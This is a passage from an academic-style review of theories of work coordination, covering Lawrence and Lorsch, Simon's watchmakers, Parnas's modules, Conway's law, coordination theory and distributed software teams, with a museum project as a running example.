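Ten firms are a small basis for such a broad theory, and the foods and container industries contributed only two each. Any other difference between the two container firms could explain why one did better. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Good collaboration may improve profits, but managers in a profitable firm may have less to quarrel about and may describe their colleagues more kindly. The study is stronger on plastics, where it compared six firms, but even there it depended heavily on managers' own reports.

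The findings about conflict are the weakest. Lawrence and Lorsch asked managers how well various proverbs described the way people in their firm handled disagreements, and used the answers to identify the three approaches. In *A Constructive Replication of the Lawrence and Lorsch Conflict Resolution Methodology*, Fry, Kidron and colleagues (1980) looked for the same three in another group of managers. They used several forms of factor analysis, a method that looks for answers that vary together, and found no clear structure. They seriously questioned whether the scale measured ways of resolving conflict. Confrontation may still work better than forcing, but the original scale is poor evidence that it does.

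Researchers also doubted Lawrence and Lorsch's measure of environmental uncertainty. Tosi, Aldag and Storey (1973) compared managers' scores on the scales with more objective measures of volatility and found no significant correlation. But Snyder and Glueck (1982) found a positive correlation between perceived and objective uncertainty when they used industry analysts' evaluations. McIver, Shimizu and Kim (2008) reviewed 77 empirical studies from the previous 20 years and concluded that scholars still disputed what environmental uncertainty meant and how to measure it.

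In a book review, Lammers describes a broader replication that Brown and Blandin attempted in the United States and Denmark. They chose electronics firms in both countries to represent high uncertainty. Their relatively secure firms were in wood products in the United States and in process industries in Denmark, so any contrast between the two countries' secure firms could reflect either the country or the kind of business.

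### Uncertainty without many links

Uncertainty and interdependence often occur together, but they require different kinds of information. In Galbraith's 1968 account, interdependence requires information from across the organization, because a decision in one department has to suit the others. Uncertainty requires recent information, because plans go out of date. His example is a machine shop where a dispatcher chooses the next job for each machine. The dispatcher knows exactly which jobs are waiting locally, but not that an urgent order will arrive from another department in an hour. If he knew, he could run a 45-minute job instead of starting a longer one that the urgent order would interrupt, which would mean setting up the machine for that job twice.

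The shop could instead compute a schedule for all departments every two weeks. The schedule would account for every link and work well until machines broke down or workers stayed home. Tightly linked work can therefore run for some time without new decisions if conditions are stable. But a unit with few outside links may need somebody to make decisions all day, using only local information. Galbraith and Lavin (1970), in *Information processing as a function of task predictability and interdependence*, also treated predictability and interdependence as separate factors.

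Thompson's scale deals mainly with the links between tasks, so it doesn't show when pooled work is missing a decision. Suppose the museum orders its 100 translated captions without deciding whether they are for schoolchildren or historians. If each translator guesses, the museum may get 100 good translations that don't belong in the same exhibition. If each one asks separately, a manager who can settle 20 questions a day will need five days. Since all the translators lack the same information, a single decision sent to everyone as a rule would answer them all at once.

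More data will not always fill such a gap. Daft and Lengel distinguish uncertainty, where people lack information, from equivocality, where they can interpret the situation in several conflicting ways. For the museum's app, somebody could count the photographs without names, but that would not settle what "bring the photographs to life" means. People have to discuss it, perhaps with a draft in front of them, and then somebody has to choose an interpretation that the others must follow.

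That person needs authority over the plan, even if few of the tasks depend on each other. A translator can settle a difficult phrase alone but can't change the audience for every caption. The authority doesn't have to go to a senior manager. Lawrence and Lorsch's results, though limited, suggest giving it to someone who knows the work well enough to judge the alternatives, so the museum could let an experienced translator decide for the group. One decision may be enough for the captions, but the app's purpose may change each time visitors try a new version, as the goals of many later crowd projects did. Whoever decides for the app therefore has to stay available throughout the project.

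## Modular design as a substitute for managers, 1962 to 2000

Designers can also try to remove dependencies before the work begins, so that nobody has to manage them later. Galbraith's self-contained tasks did this by regrouping people, whereas modular design changes the product. Designers divide the product into modules with many internal links and few links to one another, so that different people can build them without consulting each other much.

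### Simon's watchmakers

The best-known illustration comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 parts each, and telephone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if he puts it down unfinished, it falls apart. Hora joins ten parts into a stable subassembly, ten of those into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. This makes 111 subassemblies, according to the University of Colorado's notes on the paper. When a call interrupts Hora, he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

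Suppose a watchmaker has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted each time he adds a piece. Tempus needs 1,000 uninterrupted additions in a row, so on average he attempts about 2.3 million additions for every watch he finishes. Hora attempts about 1,170, so he is about 2,000 times as fast. Simon's figure was 4,000, which is too high by a factor of two. According to study questions from MIT, Nancy Lynch pointed out the error in his calculation.

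Hora's method works only if the watch has subassemblies that hold together by themselves. Simon thought many complex systems have a similar property, which he called near-decomposability, meaning that interactions within each subsystem are stronger than interactions between subsystems. Each part therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, as Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* explains. A museum's teachers may talk to each other all day and to the shop's staff once a month. The museum can plan a week's teaching without considering the shop, although over a year the number of school visits will affect what the shop sells.

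### Information hiding

Where designers divide a product matters as much as whether they divide it. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways to divide a program that indexes lines of text, such as book titles. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end and lists all the versions alphabetically, so a reader can look up a title by any of its words.

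Parnas expected most programmers to draw a flowchart and turn each step into a module. One module reads the titles, one makes the shifted versions, one sorts them, one prints them, and a fifth controls the order in which the others run. (The fixed workflows that later organized online crowds also divided work by steps.) All five modules depend on how the computer stores the titles, so if the team decides to store the characters differently, it has to change every module.

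Parnas's alternative put storage in its own module. The other modules can call it to get the third character of the second word of a title, but their programmers don't need to know how it stores that character, so a new storage format affects only that module. Parnas listed five decisions that a team might want to change. His alternative confined each change to one module, while the flowchart design did so only for a change to the input format.

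He called this principle information hiding. Designers first list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then design each module to hide one of them from the other modules. This also lets people start working separately sooner. Programmers using the flowchart design have to work out detailed storage formats together, while programmers using the alternative mainly have to agree on the functions' names, inputs and outputs.

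The example is small enough that a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, and Parnas asked readers to treat it as if it were a large project. His evidence was mostly his own analysis, although students had successfully used the alternative design in a class project. He also acknowledged that he had made a mistake in that design by specifying the order in which one module would deliver the shifted titles, which unnecessarily ruled out some other designs.

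### Counting the links between modules

A design structure matrix lets us count the links that remain between parts of a project after the work is divided. Each component has a row and a column. An X means that the row's component may have to change if the column's component does. The matrix below describes an invented version of the museum's app. The screen designer is responsible for components A, B and C, and the database designer for D and E.

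Before the designers agree on an interface:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Browsing page | – | X | | X | X |
| B. Photograph page | X | – | | X | |
| C. Upload form | | X | – | X | |
| D. Photograph records | X | | X | – | X |
| E. Search index | X | | | X | – |

Seven of the 12 links cross from one designer's module to the other's. The designers now agree on an interface for requesting photographs. They leave out uploads because nobody has decided what information visitors must supply with their own photographs.

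After they agree on the interface:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Browsing page | – | X | | | |
| B. Photograph page | X | – | | | |
| C. Upload form | | X | – | X | |
| D. Photograph records | | | X | – | X |
| E. Search index | | | | X | – |

Only 2 links still cross between the modules. In place of the other 5, both designers now depend on the agreement.

The 2 remaining links matter more than their number suggests, because changes can spread along chains. A change to the photograph page may require changes to the upload form, the photograph records and then the search index. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, measure this with propagation cost, the average share of a system's components that a change to one component could affect, directly or indirectly, counting the changed component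 itself. The app's propagation cost falls from 100% before the agreement to 76% after it. It would fall to 44% if the designers also agreed on how to handle uploads and removed the last 2 crossing links.

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark called such agreements design rules in a book published in 2000. The rules cover a system's overall structure, its interfaces and the tests its modules must pass. The tests replace part of a manager's work of integrating the results, since each team can check its own module against them. According to *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016), designers arrive at the rules by mapping the dependencies, working out what causes them, and choosing which ones to eliminate by making a rule. Baldwin and Clark's main historical case was IBM's System/360, which they considered the first modular computer system. After IBM introduced it, specialized firms could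 enter the industry by making individual modules.

Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues applied Baldwin and Clark's theory to Parnas's indexing program in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*. They represented the program's designs in design structure matrices, estimated their value and got results consistent with Parnas's conclusions.

### Conway's law and Brooks's formula

Conway (1968) argued in *How do committees invent* that organizations that design systems will produce designs that copy their own communication structures. Colfer and Baldwin explain his reasoning. Two components rarely work together by chance, so a working link between them implies that their designers agreed on an interface. If two groups never talk, their components are unlikely to have such a link. A manager who divides people into groups has therefore already ruled out some designs.

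The *Harvard Business Review* rejected Conway's paper because, as he recalls, he had not proved his thesis. The magazine *Datamation* published it instead. Frederick Brooks later cited the paper in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) and named its idea Conway's law.

Brooks also used the number of possible conversations to explain why adding people to a software project may not speed it up. If each of n people has to coordinate with each of the others, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five people form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225, more than 120 times as many. *How do committees invent* already contained a rougher formula, about half the square of the number of people. Conway concluded that even a moderately small organization has to restrict communication so that people can get any work done. He also objected to treating two people for a year and a hundred people for a week as equal resources just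 because they cost about the same. He expected two well-chosen people to design the better system.

The formula counts every pair who could talk, even if they have no reason to, as with the museum's caption translators. Grouping people also reduces the number of pairs. If fifty people form five teams of ten, and one member speaks for each team, there are 225 pairs within teams and 10 among the representatives, or 235 in all. If everyone deals only with one of the fifty, who acts as coordinator, there are 49 pairs, although the coordinator may become overloaded like Galbraith's managers. The formula also leaves out how long each conversation takes, and it doesn't apply when everyone can get the same information from a written notice. It fits best when each person's work depends on everyone else's.

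### Do organizations mirror their products?

Thompson expected organizations to arrange their groups to suit the dependencies in the work, while Conway expected the dependencies in a design to follow the groups that already existed. Both therefore predicted that people whose parts depend on each other would have closer ties, such as frequent communication, a shared workplace or the same employer. Researchers call this match between ties and dependencies mirroring.

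Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of mirroring. Fifty of them looked for it within firms, between firms or across whole industries, and 35 found it, 11 found it in part and 4 did not. Studies of open collaborative projects found mirroring much less often. Most of these projects were open-source software projects, where anyone may read and change the code. Of the 18 studies, 5 found mirroring, 3 found it in part and 10 did not.

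In 5 of those 10 studies, contributors formed temporary groups that worked closely together. In another 4, the core developers worked on many modules, so no module had its own team. Colfer and Baldwin considered the remaining study flawed. They also found evidence that contributors could coordinate through the software itself. A contributor looks at the current code, changes it, sees what happens and can restore an earlier version if the change causes damage. Contributors can work this way without talking to each other, as long as none of them has to predict what another will do.

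MacCormack and colleagues tested mirroring differently, by comparing five pairs of products with similar functions to see whether loosely organized groups write more modular software. In each pair, the open-source product had the lower propagation cost. In financial software, it was 7.7% for the open-source product and 47.1% for the commercial one. The figure for the open-source spreadsheet Gnumeric was unusually high, at 23.6%, but one person had made almost 40% of its recorded changes, so its developers were less loosely organized than the others. This result is compatible with Colfer and Baldwin's count, because a scattered community may write modular code even if its members don't divide themselves up by module.

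The direction of causation is less clear. MacCormack and colleagues note that Gnumeric's tightly linked code may have discouraged new contributors, in which case the design shaped the organization. Five pairs are also a small sample. Commercial firms rarely share their code, so some of the comparisons used the first public release of a formerly commercial product.

Mirroring does not always improve performance either. Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 64 studies of firm performance. Firms with mirroring did well in 21 studies, and firms without it did badly in 10. But firms without mirroring did well in 13, and firms with it did badly in 6. Firms did well in another 20 with partial mirroring, meaning they knew more about other parts of the system than their own tasks required. (The counts total more than 64, apparently because some studies had more than one finding.) No study found partial mirroring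 failing, but Colfer and Baldwin warn that researchers often choose successful firms to study.

Five of the six bad results for mirroring occurred because the firms had organized themselves around the current design and were slow to respond when somebody found a better way to connect the parts. This happened to established makers of photolithography equipment, which is used to make computer chips. Their engineers understood the existing modules but had trouble seeing the advantages of a new arrangement.

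### When the interface is wrong

In the ten studies where firms did badly without mirroring, the failures also had a common cause, which Colfer and Baldwin call premature modularization. The firms divided the work as if the modules were independent, before they understood how the parts affected one another, and then had to deal with unexpected links as they appeared. During the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, Ford tried to move the design and testing of car modules to its suppliers quickly, and failed. Hyundai went more slowly and appeared to be succeeding.

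Even a detailed specification may not replace conversation if people interpret it differently. Chrysler gave a supplier explicit interface specifications for the windshield wipers of the Jeep Cherokee, but the supplier misunderstood some of them. The design failed, and the two firms had to start over. The second attempt, during which their engineers met in person and telephoned every day, succeeded.

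A wrong interface is hard to change because people on both sides have built on it. To drop browsing by family, for example, the museum's designers would have to change the agreement, the screens and the database. Firms can still change their interfaces. When outside developers rejected the code of the Mozilla web browser as too complex, a team at Netscape made it more modular while keeping the same functions, but the firm had to make this a priority for the team. Conway thought the first design was almost never the best one, so he wanted design organizations to stay flexible enough to change it.

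Somebody also has to know the system well enough to choose the interfaces. Studies of firms that combine many suppliers' components into complex products found that these firms "know more than they make". They need this wider knowledge to coordinate the suppliers, even when the product is modular. Modular design therefore moves much of the work of dividing a project and fitting it together to the beginning, where a manager can do it once, but it can't do this for parts that nobody understands yet. The museum could fix the interface for browsing now, but someone with authority over both halves of the app would have to handle uploads until a trial showed what visitors wanted to add.

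## Coordination theory, 1990 to 1997

Designers can't remove every dependency, so somebody or something has to manage the rest. In the early 1990s Thomas Malone, of MIT, and Kevin Crowston set out to list the ways to do this. They found similar problems in fields whose researchers often didn't know each other's work. For example, a programmer who divides one processor's time among several programs has much the same problem as a foreman who divides one machine's time among several workers.

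### Tasks instead of departments

Malone and Crowston's *What is Coordination Theory and How Can It Help Design Cooperative Work* (1990) started from a dictionary definition of coordination as working together harmoniously, then narrowed it to exclude the work itself. Their 1994 paper, *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, defined coordination as "managing dependencies between activities", so activities that don't depend on each other need no coordination.

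Thompson, like Lawrence and Lorsch, had written about dependencies between units of an organization, but Malone and Crowston described dependencies between activities. Crowston, Rubleske and Howison (2005), in *Coordination Theory*, explain that this makes it easier to work out what happens when a task moves from one person to another. Suppose the museum's translator also learns to typeset the booklet. The link between translator and typesetter disappears from a chart of people but remains on a chart of activities, because the Spanish text still has to fit the pages. Malone had at first defined coordination as requiring several actors, but he and Crowston dropped this condition because one person who performs several linked activities also has to coordinate them.

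Activities depend on each other through resources, meaning anything an activity needs or produces, such as materials, information and people's time. P2P Foundation's *Coordination Theory* quotes one of the theory's developers, who names three elementary dependencies: flow, sharing and fit. He hypothesizes that every other dependency is a special case or a combination of these.

### Flow, sharing and fit

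In a flow dependency, one activity produces something that another uses. The product must be usable and arrive at the right time and place. People can meet each requirement in several ways. To make the Spanish text usable, the translator can follow a standard format, ask the typesetter how long each page may be, or plan the pages with the typesetter. To get the timing right, the two can follow a schedule, or the translator can announce that a text is ready, or the typesetter can keep checking. Getting the text to the right place may take only a shared folder, but physical goods need transport and perhaps storage.

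In a sharing dependency, several activities need the same resource. Any number of translators can use one style guide, as long as somebody makes sure they all have the same version. Workers can't all use one machine at once, but they can take turns. Malone and Crowston describe three workers who could use the machine first come, first served, have time slots assigned in advance, let a manager decide who uses it, or bid for it.

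People's time is also limited, so Malone and Crowston treated task assignment as a kind of resource sharing. A manager can choose a worker, the next free worker can take the next task, or workers can bid. They describe a bidding scheme that Smith and Davis formalized in 1981 for computer networks. A computer with a task to assign announces it to the others. Those that can do it reply with their qualifications and availability, and the first computer picks one. With ten candidates this can take 21 messages: ten announcements, ten bids and one award. A manager who already knows who is free needs only two messages, a request and an assignment, but keeping track of who is free takes more messages.

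Malone and Smith used mathematical models to compare such arrangements and found that none was best on every count. Decentralized markets were much less vulnerable to failures than centralized schemes but had higher coordination costs. Hierarchies with a separate set of workers for each product had low coordination costs but left some capacity unused, which raised production costs.

In a fit dependency, several activities jointly make one output, so their results have to work together. Crowston and colleagues give the example of a software system with hundreds of features, each supported by a different team. A change to one feature can unexpectedly break another, but the teams would be overloaded if they all told each other everything. Instead, they can agree on interfaces, review each other's plans or build a prototype to expose conflicts.

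Malone and Crowston also included the relation between a goal and its subtasks. Usually somebody chooses a goal and divides it into activities. But people may also notice that what they are already doing could serve a new goal with small additions. Malone and Crowston think a new interdisciplinary research group may begin this way. In either case, the subtasks together have to achieve the goal. Crowston and colleagues warn that software analysts can easily concentrate on their own component and lose sight of the whole system.

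| Dependency | Possible mechanisms | Nearest of Thompson's kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Flow: usability | Common standard, asking the user, joint design | Sequential, or reciprocal if work goes back and forth |
| Flow: timing | Schedule, notification, checking | Sequential |
| Flow: location | Delivery, storage, shared folder | Sequential |
| Sharing | Manager's choice, first come first served, time slots, bidding | No close match |
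| Task assignment | Manager's choice, next free worker, bidding, self-selection | No close match |
| Fit | Agreed interface, joint review, prototype | Pooled or reciprocal |
| Goal and subtasks | Division from above, agreement among people already at work | No close match |

Malone and Crowston's dependencies match Thompson's types only loosely because he asked how units contribute to one another, while they asked what the units' activities have in common. His pooled units contribute to a common result, as the caption translators do, but may share no scarce resource. Two museum teams that need the same conservator share a scarce resource, even if they never make anything together. Reciprocal interdependence may be two flows in opposite directions or a fit dependency, like the one between the app's screens and its database.

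Thompson also matched each kind of interdependence with one way to coordinate it, but a single flow can use all three. For example, the translator and typesetter may use a standard format, follow a schedule and phone each other when a text runs long.

### Why mechanisms create more work

Because most dependencies have several possible mechanisms, a manager is one option among many. But every mechanism is itself an activity, which takes time and may depend on other activities. Crowston and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant. Waiters manage the flow of food from the kitchen to the customers by taking orders and carrying plates. This creates a new flow between cooking and serving, because the waiter has to know when a dish is ready. The cook can shout or ring a bell, or the waiter can keep looking into the kitchen. If customers ordered by computer and collected their own food, the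 restaurant would not need waiters, but the customers would have to find out when their food was ready.

Replacing a manager also creates new work. If the museum's translators choose their own captions, nobody has to assign them, but somebody has to keep a list of the captions already taken, and the translators need a rule for when two of them claim the same caption at once. This work may still take less time than the manager's work did, but any comparison of the two has to include it.

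### How one company fixed bugs

Crowston showed how to analyze a whole process in his 1997 paper, *A Coordination Theory Approach to Organizational Process Design*. He studied how a large computer manufacturer fixed bugs in the kernel of an operating system, the core program on which the rest of the software relies. The kernel had about one million lines of code. Crowston interviewed 12 people, some more than once, and collected documents. He cross-checked their accounts, partly because the official procedure often differed from what people did. Crowston (2005), in *The bug fixing process in proprietary and Free/Libre Open Source Software*, compared the same case with the open-source Linux kernel.

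He began with the activities any organization would need: noticing a problem, diagnosing it, designing a fix, writing the code and rebuilding the system with it. Much of the rest of the process was coordination.

When a customer reported a problem, staff at a response center searched a database of known bugs. If the problem was new, they sent it to a marketing engineer, who searched again, asked for missing details and tried to reproduce it. The marketing engineer decided which module was probably at fault and forwarded the report to the group responsible. Somebody there passed it to the module's owner, the one engineer who made all changes to that module. The owner designed a fix, consulted the owners of any other modules it might affect, and got management's approval. Finally, an integration group rebuilt and tested the whole system.

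Crowston then listed the resources, including bug reports, engineers' time and code modules, and looked for dependencies among these resources and the activities.

| Dependency | The company's mechanism | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Two reports describe the same bug | Staff search a database | Developers mark duplicates later |
| An engineer needs a usable report | A marketing engineer checks it | The developer asks the customer |
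| Two fixes change the same module | One owner makes both | Software tracks or merges the changes |
| A bug needs somebody to fix it | The module's owner gets it | Assignment by workload, bidding or self-selection |
| A fix has to suit other modules | Engineers consult colleagues from memory | Formal interfaces and a record of who uses them |
| A fix has to be good enough to release | Managers approve it | More testing |

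The formal mechanism for keeping modules compatible was a library of 800 to 900 documents, including manuals and specifications, that described the modules' interfaces. The library had lists of about 1,000 people who had requested documents, so that engineers could tell them about changes. But the lists missed programmers who borrowed each other's documents or copied pieces of code. In practice, engineers relied mostly on what they knew about their colleagues' work.

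### Giving each bug an owner

During the study, the company set up a support group whose engineers owned changes instead of modules. An engineer who took on a bug made all the necessary changes, in any module, so the group could assign work to whoever was free.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose one engineer knows module A and another knows module B, and ten bugs arrive, nine in A and one in B. A bug takes half a day for an engineer who knows the module and a full day for one who doesn't. If each engineer owns a module, the first works for 4.5 days and the second for half a day. If the second engineer also takes two of the bugs in A, they finish all ten after 3.5 days, but their combined work rises from 5 days to 6 because the second engineer is slower in unfamiliar code. Sharing bugs this way suits a company that wants to answer customers quickly, unless learning the other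 modules takes too long.

It also lets both engineers change module A at the same time, which creates a sharing dependency that module ownership had avoided. The company managed this dependency with a source control system. An engineer checked out a file, and nobody else could modify it until the engineer returned it. Linux's system lets people change the same file in parallel and identifies conflicts afterward. This saves time waiting, but somebody may have to reconcile two changes.

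Linux developers also assigned themselves to bugs, so a few people made many changes and most made only a few. Crowston thinks most companies would dislike such an uneven distribution. Self-selection replaced the manager who assigns work, but somebody still had to decide what went into the official system. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, made that decision for every release. He became overloaded, and developers often sent a change again because they couldn't tell whether he had rejected it or hadn't had time to look at it. One developer concluded that "Linus doesn't scale". The project later adopted a bug database and a source control system, which helped keep track of changes, but Torvalds still made the official releases.

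### Does the theory only classify?

Critics have objected that coordination theory isn't a theory, because it supplies categories but no list of testable relationships. Malone and Crowston themselves used the word "theory" with some hesitation, describing the field as a collection of analogies, scattered results and partial frameworks. Crowston acknowledged in his 1997 paper that the bug-fixing case doesn't formally test the theory. The evidence comes from one group in one company, and he didn't measure whether any of the alternatives worked better.

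Later researchers used the definition more than the categories. Crowston and colleagues found 287 publications that cited the theory up to 2004 and were able to read 232. About half, 115, merely mentioned it. Another 63 used only the definition, 10 also used the framework of actors, tasks and resources, and 46 made some use of the list of dependencies and mechanisms. (These figures add up to 234, not 232.) Malone and his associates wrote 11 of the 46. Most of the work that applied the list assumed, without testing, that a mechanism from one setting would work in another. In *Tools for inventing organizations* (1999), Malone, Crowston and colleagues collected examples of how different organizations perform similar processes, which managers could search for alternatives. But Crowston and colleagues concede that researchers are far from knowing which conditions favor one mechanism over another.

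They reply that theories contain concepts as well as laws, and that concepts help people see patterns. Crowston adds that the right test is whether people find the theory useful when they redesign a process. That is a low standard, since people can find a checklist useful even if it leads them to a worse process. A better reply is that the categories imply predictions about what kind of trouble follows when a dependency has no suitable mechanism. If nobody manages usability, we should expect people to send back work they can't use. Poor timing should leave workers waiting, and unmanaged sharing should lead them to overwrite each other's changes. If nobody manages fit, parts that pass their own tests should fail when they are combined.

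The computer manufacturer had a failure of this last kind. A word processor began to cause mysterious crashes after its developers used a low-level operating system function that changed between releases. They worked in a different division from the kernel engineers, and neither group knew what the other was doing. The company kept modules compatible mainly through personal knowledge, which Crowston reports worked less well across divisions because people in different divisions talked less. If so, failures of this kind should be more common between divisions than within them. This incident fits that prediction, but confirming it would require counting the failures in both places and allowing for the number of links.

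The prediction is also easy to make after the fact, since anyone who investigates a failure can find a dependency that nobody managed. To test it fairly, researchers would have to list the dependencies and mechanisms before the work began and say which failures they expected. This is feasible for bug fixing, where much the same activities recur with every bug report, but much harder for the museum's app, whose activities keep changing.

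## Tightly coupled work at a distance, 1991 to 2014

The kernel engineers in Crowston's study kept their modules compatible mostly through what they knew about one another's work. During the 1990s, companies began to split such work between cities and countries, so colleagues had fewer chances to learn what the others were doing. Psychologists had already studied how two people in a conversation know they have understood each other, which is a smaller version of the same problem.

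### How people know they have been understood

Collaborators have common ground when they know the same things and know that they share this knowledge. Suppose both of the museum's app designers have noticed that a third of the photographs lack names, but neither knows that the other has noticed. Neither can then count on the other to take the missing names into account.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call adding to common ground "grounding". A speaker presents something, and the listener accepts it by showing that they understood. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car but stumbles over the last word. She checks that he said "car" and answers no only after he confirms it. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had not managed to ask his question until Barbara showed that she understood it. Listeners usually show understanding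 with less trouble, by nodding, continuing to pay attention or giving a reply that makes sense.

People keep talking until both believe they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. A listener may need only the gist of some gossip, but needs every digit of a telephone number. In a study of calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

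Clark and Brennan argue that speakers and listeners try to minimize their combined effort. Face to face, a speaker can offer a rough description and let the listener ask about it. A letter writer has reason to be more careful, because a question and its answer may take days. The table lists some differences between media that affect this choice.

| Medium | Same surroundings | See each other | Hear each other | Receive at once | Reread messages | Revise before sending |
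|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Video | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Telephone | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Live typed chat | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Email | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In an experiment by Cohen that fits this argument, tutors taught students to assemble a pump. On the telephone, tutors first got the student to identify a part and then said what to do with it. At a keyboard, they put the description and the instruction into one message. Clark and Brennan explain that producing a message and taking turns both require more effort at a keyboard, so people try to do more in each turn. This makes misunderstandings more likely, and they also take more work to repair.

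Waiting for replies can take longer than writing them. Suppose the museum's designers need six messages to agree on what counts as a family. In the same room, this might take two minutes. By email, if each of the five replies takes three working hours to arrive, it would take 15 hours, or nearly two working days.

Email suits some coordination better than meetings do. Working groups in a study by Finholt, Sproull and Kiesler preferred to negotiate face to face but to use email for schedules, task assignments and progress reports, where a written record is useful. Such messages can communicate a plan between sites but are less suited to making one.

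### What makes distance matter

In *Distance Matters*, Olson and Olson (2000) drew on more than ten years of field and laboratory research to propose four conditions for successful remote work: common ground, loosely coupled work, readiness to collaborate and readiness to use the technology.

They used "coupling" to mean the extent and kind of communication that work requires. Tightly coupled work, such as designing software together at a whiteboard, is ambiguous or nonroutine, depends heavily on several people's abilities and needs frequent, complex exchanges. A travel voucher must be approved before anyone can pay it, but the steps are so routine that nobody needs to discuss them. The concept therefore combines Thompson's interdependence with Galbraith's uncertainty. Coupling can also change during a project, as when coauthors plan an article together and then write their sections separately.

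Readiness to collaborate depends largely on incentives. Consultants at one firm did not adopt Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and knowledge, because the firm rewarded them for competing with one another. Readiness to use the technology depends on habits as well as equipment, so a company that does not use email is unlikely to adopt screen sharing.

In a laboratory study, Olson and Olson and their colleagues gave more than 70 three-person groups an hour and a half to design an automatic post office. The members of each group had worked together before. Remote groups with a shared editor and an audio connection produced worse designs than groups in one room. Remote groups that also had video produced designs as good as those of groups in one room, but they spent more effort clarifying what they meant and deciding how to proceed. Another experiment suggests that video matters most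 to people with little common ground. Pairs from different countries, who spoke English as a second language, did better at reconciling two slightly different maps when they could see each other.

The field evidence comes mainly from teams that tried to work closely with distant colleagues on hard problems, then gradually used the remote technology less and reorganized the work. One software group divided its design into loosely coupled modules and gave all the work on each module to a single site. A computer company stopped combining its financial figures by product line, which had required people in different places to reconcile them, and combined them by region instead.

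Olson and Olson also observed six software teams that each shared a room. The teams produced twice as much per unit of staff time as the company's average. But they had also just learned a new development method and had no other projects, so the gain cannot be attributed to the shared rooms alone.

Olson and Olson's main example of successful remote work is harder to interpret. More than 1,000 engineers at four main sites of a telecommunications company maintained and extended millions of lines of code. Software design is one of their standard examples of tightly coupled work, but they classified this case as moderately to loosely coupled because the engineers shared a detailed process and knew who owned what. New engineers needed about two years to learn what the others knew. If shared knowledge can turn tight coupling into loose coupling, almost any remote success could be classified as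 loosely coupled after the fact. A fair test would rate the coupling before the work began, and separately from the workers' common ground. Olson and Olson presented their claims as hypotheses that still needed validation.

### How much longer distributed changes took

Herbsleb and Mockus (2003) measured one drawback of distance in a large field study, *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*. They analyzed all the changes that two departments of the telecommunications company Lucent made to their software between July 1997 and July 1999. Each change began with a request to fix a problem or add a function, and the company's records showed who made the request, who changed the code and when.

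| Department | Main locations | Changes | Average time, one site | Average time, several sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Britain, Germany, India | 2,227 | 5 days | 12.7 days |
| B | United States, Ireland | 4,974 | 7 days | 18 days |

Changes that involved several sites took about two and a half times as long as single-site changes in both departments. The time ran from the first code edit to the last, so it excluded any wait before the work started.

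But when Herbsleb and Mockus compared changes that were alike in size, number of modules affected, number of people and several other respects, distance had no significant effect of its own on how long the changes took. Distributed changes involved more people, and changes with more people took longer. This held in department A even when they left out changes made by a single person. They finished analyzing department A before testing the explanation on department B, so they are less likely to have fitted it to chance patterns.

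Despite this result, distance could still cause delay indirectly, if working across sites brings more people into a change and those people slow it down. Herbsleb and Mockus suggest that cross-site work does involve more people, because people have weaker networks at other sites. Employees surveyed in department A dealt with an average of 16 people at their own site in a typical week and about five elsewhere. They found it harder to work out whom to contact at other sites and received less timely news of changed plans. They reported roughly two delays a month in getting information or decisions from their own site and about as many from other sites, but the average delay lasted 0.9 days locally and 2.4 days across sites.

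The survey suggests that coordination was not the only problem. Employees reported no more disagreement about priorities across sites than within them, but they felt less like part of one team with distant colleagues and said they got less help from them. The records can't show what would have happened if people at a single site had made the same change. A difficult change may need experts from two sites and take longer because it is difficult, and the number of modules or alterations may not capture that difficulty.

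Herbsleb and Grinter found more direct signs of lost communication in a case study of another distributed software project. The hardest part of the project was fitting the components together, largely because informal communication between sites had broken down. That task is the part of a manager's work that depends on knowing how separate pieces will interact.

### When tight coupling helps

Bjørn and colleagues (2014), in *Does Distance Still Matter?*, compared four ethnographic studies of global software development. They agreed with Olson and Olson that common ground and readiness to collaborate still mattered, but thought the claims about coupling and technology needed refining. They argued that remote workers are more likely to make the extra effort that collaboration requires when their tasks are closely coupled. Splitting the work into separate modules may therefore have a drawback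 that Olson and Olson's advice leaves out, because people who rarely need each other have little reason to stay in touch.

The two findings can both be true if tight coupling makes remote work take more effort but also gives people more reason to make that effort. The laboratory groups with video fit this explanation, since they matched the quality of work done in one room but spent more effort managing the conversation. Teams may also behave differently when they can avoid doing the difficult work remotely. The groups Olson and Olson observed could move that work to one site, while a team whose experts have to stay in different countries may have to learn to work together at a distance. By 2014 such teams could also draw on years of practice with chat, video and shared files.

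Researchers could test this explanation by assigning distributed teams to tasks with tighter or looser coupling and measuring both their effort and their results. They would also need to vary whether teams could reorganize the work. Tightly coupled teams should spend more time coordinating, and they should do well if they have the means and a reason to keep coordinating. If they still do worse under those conditions, Olson and Olson's original claim is closer to the truth. The four ethnographic studies can show that tight coupling sometimes brings remote workers together, but not how often.

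### Coordinating without constant talk

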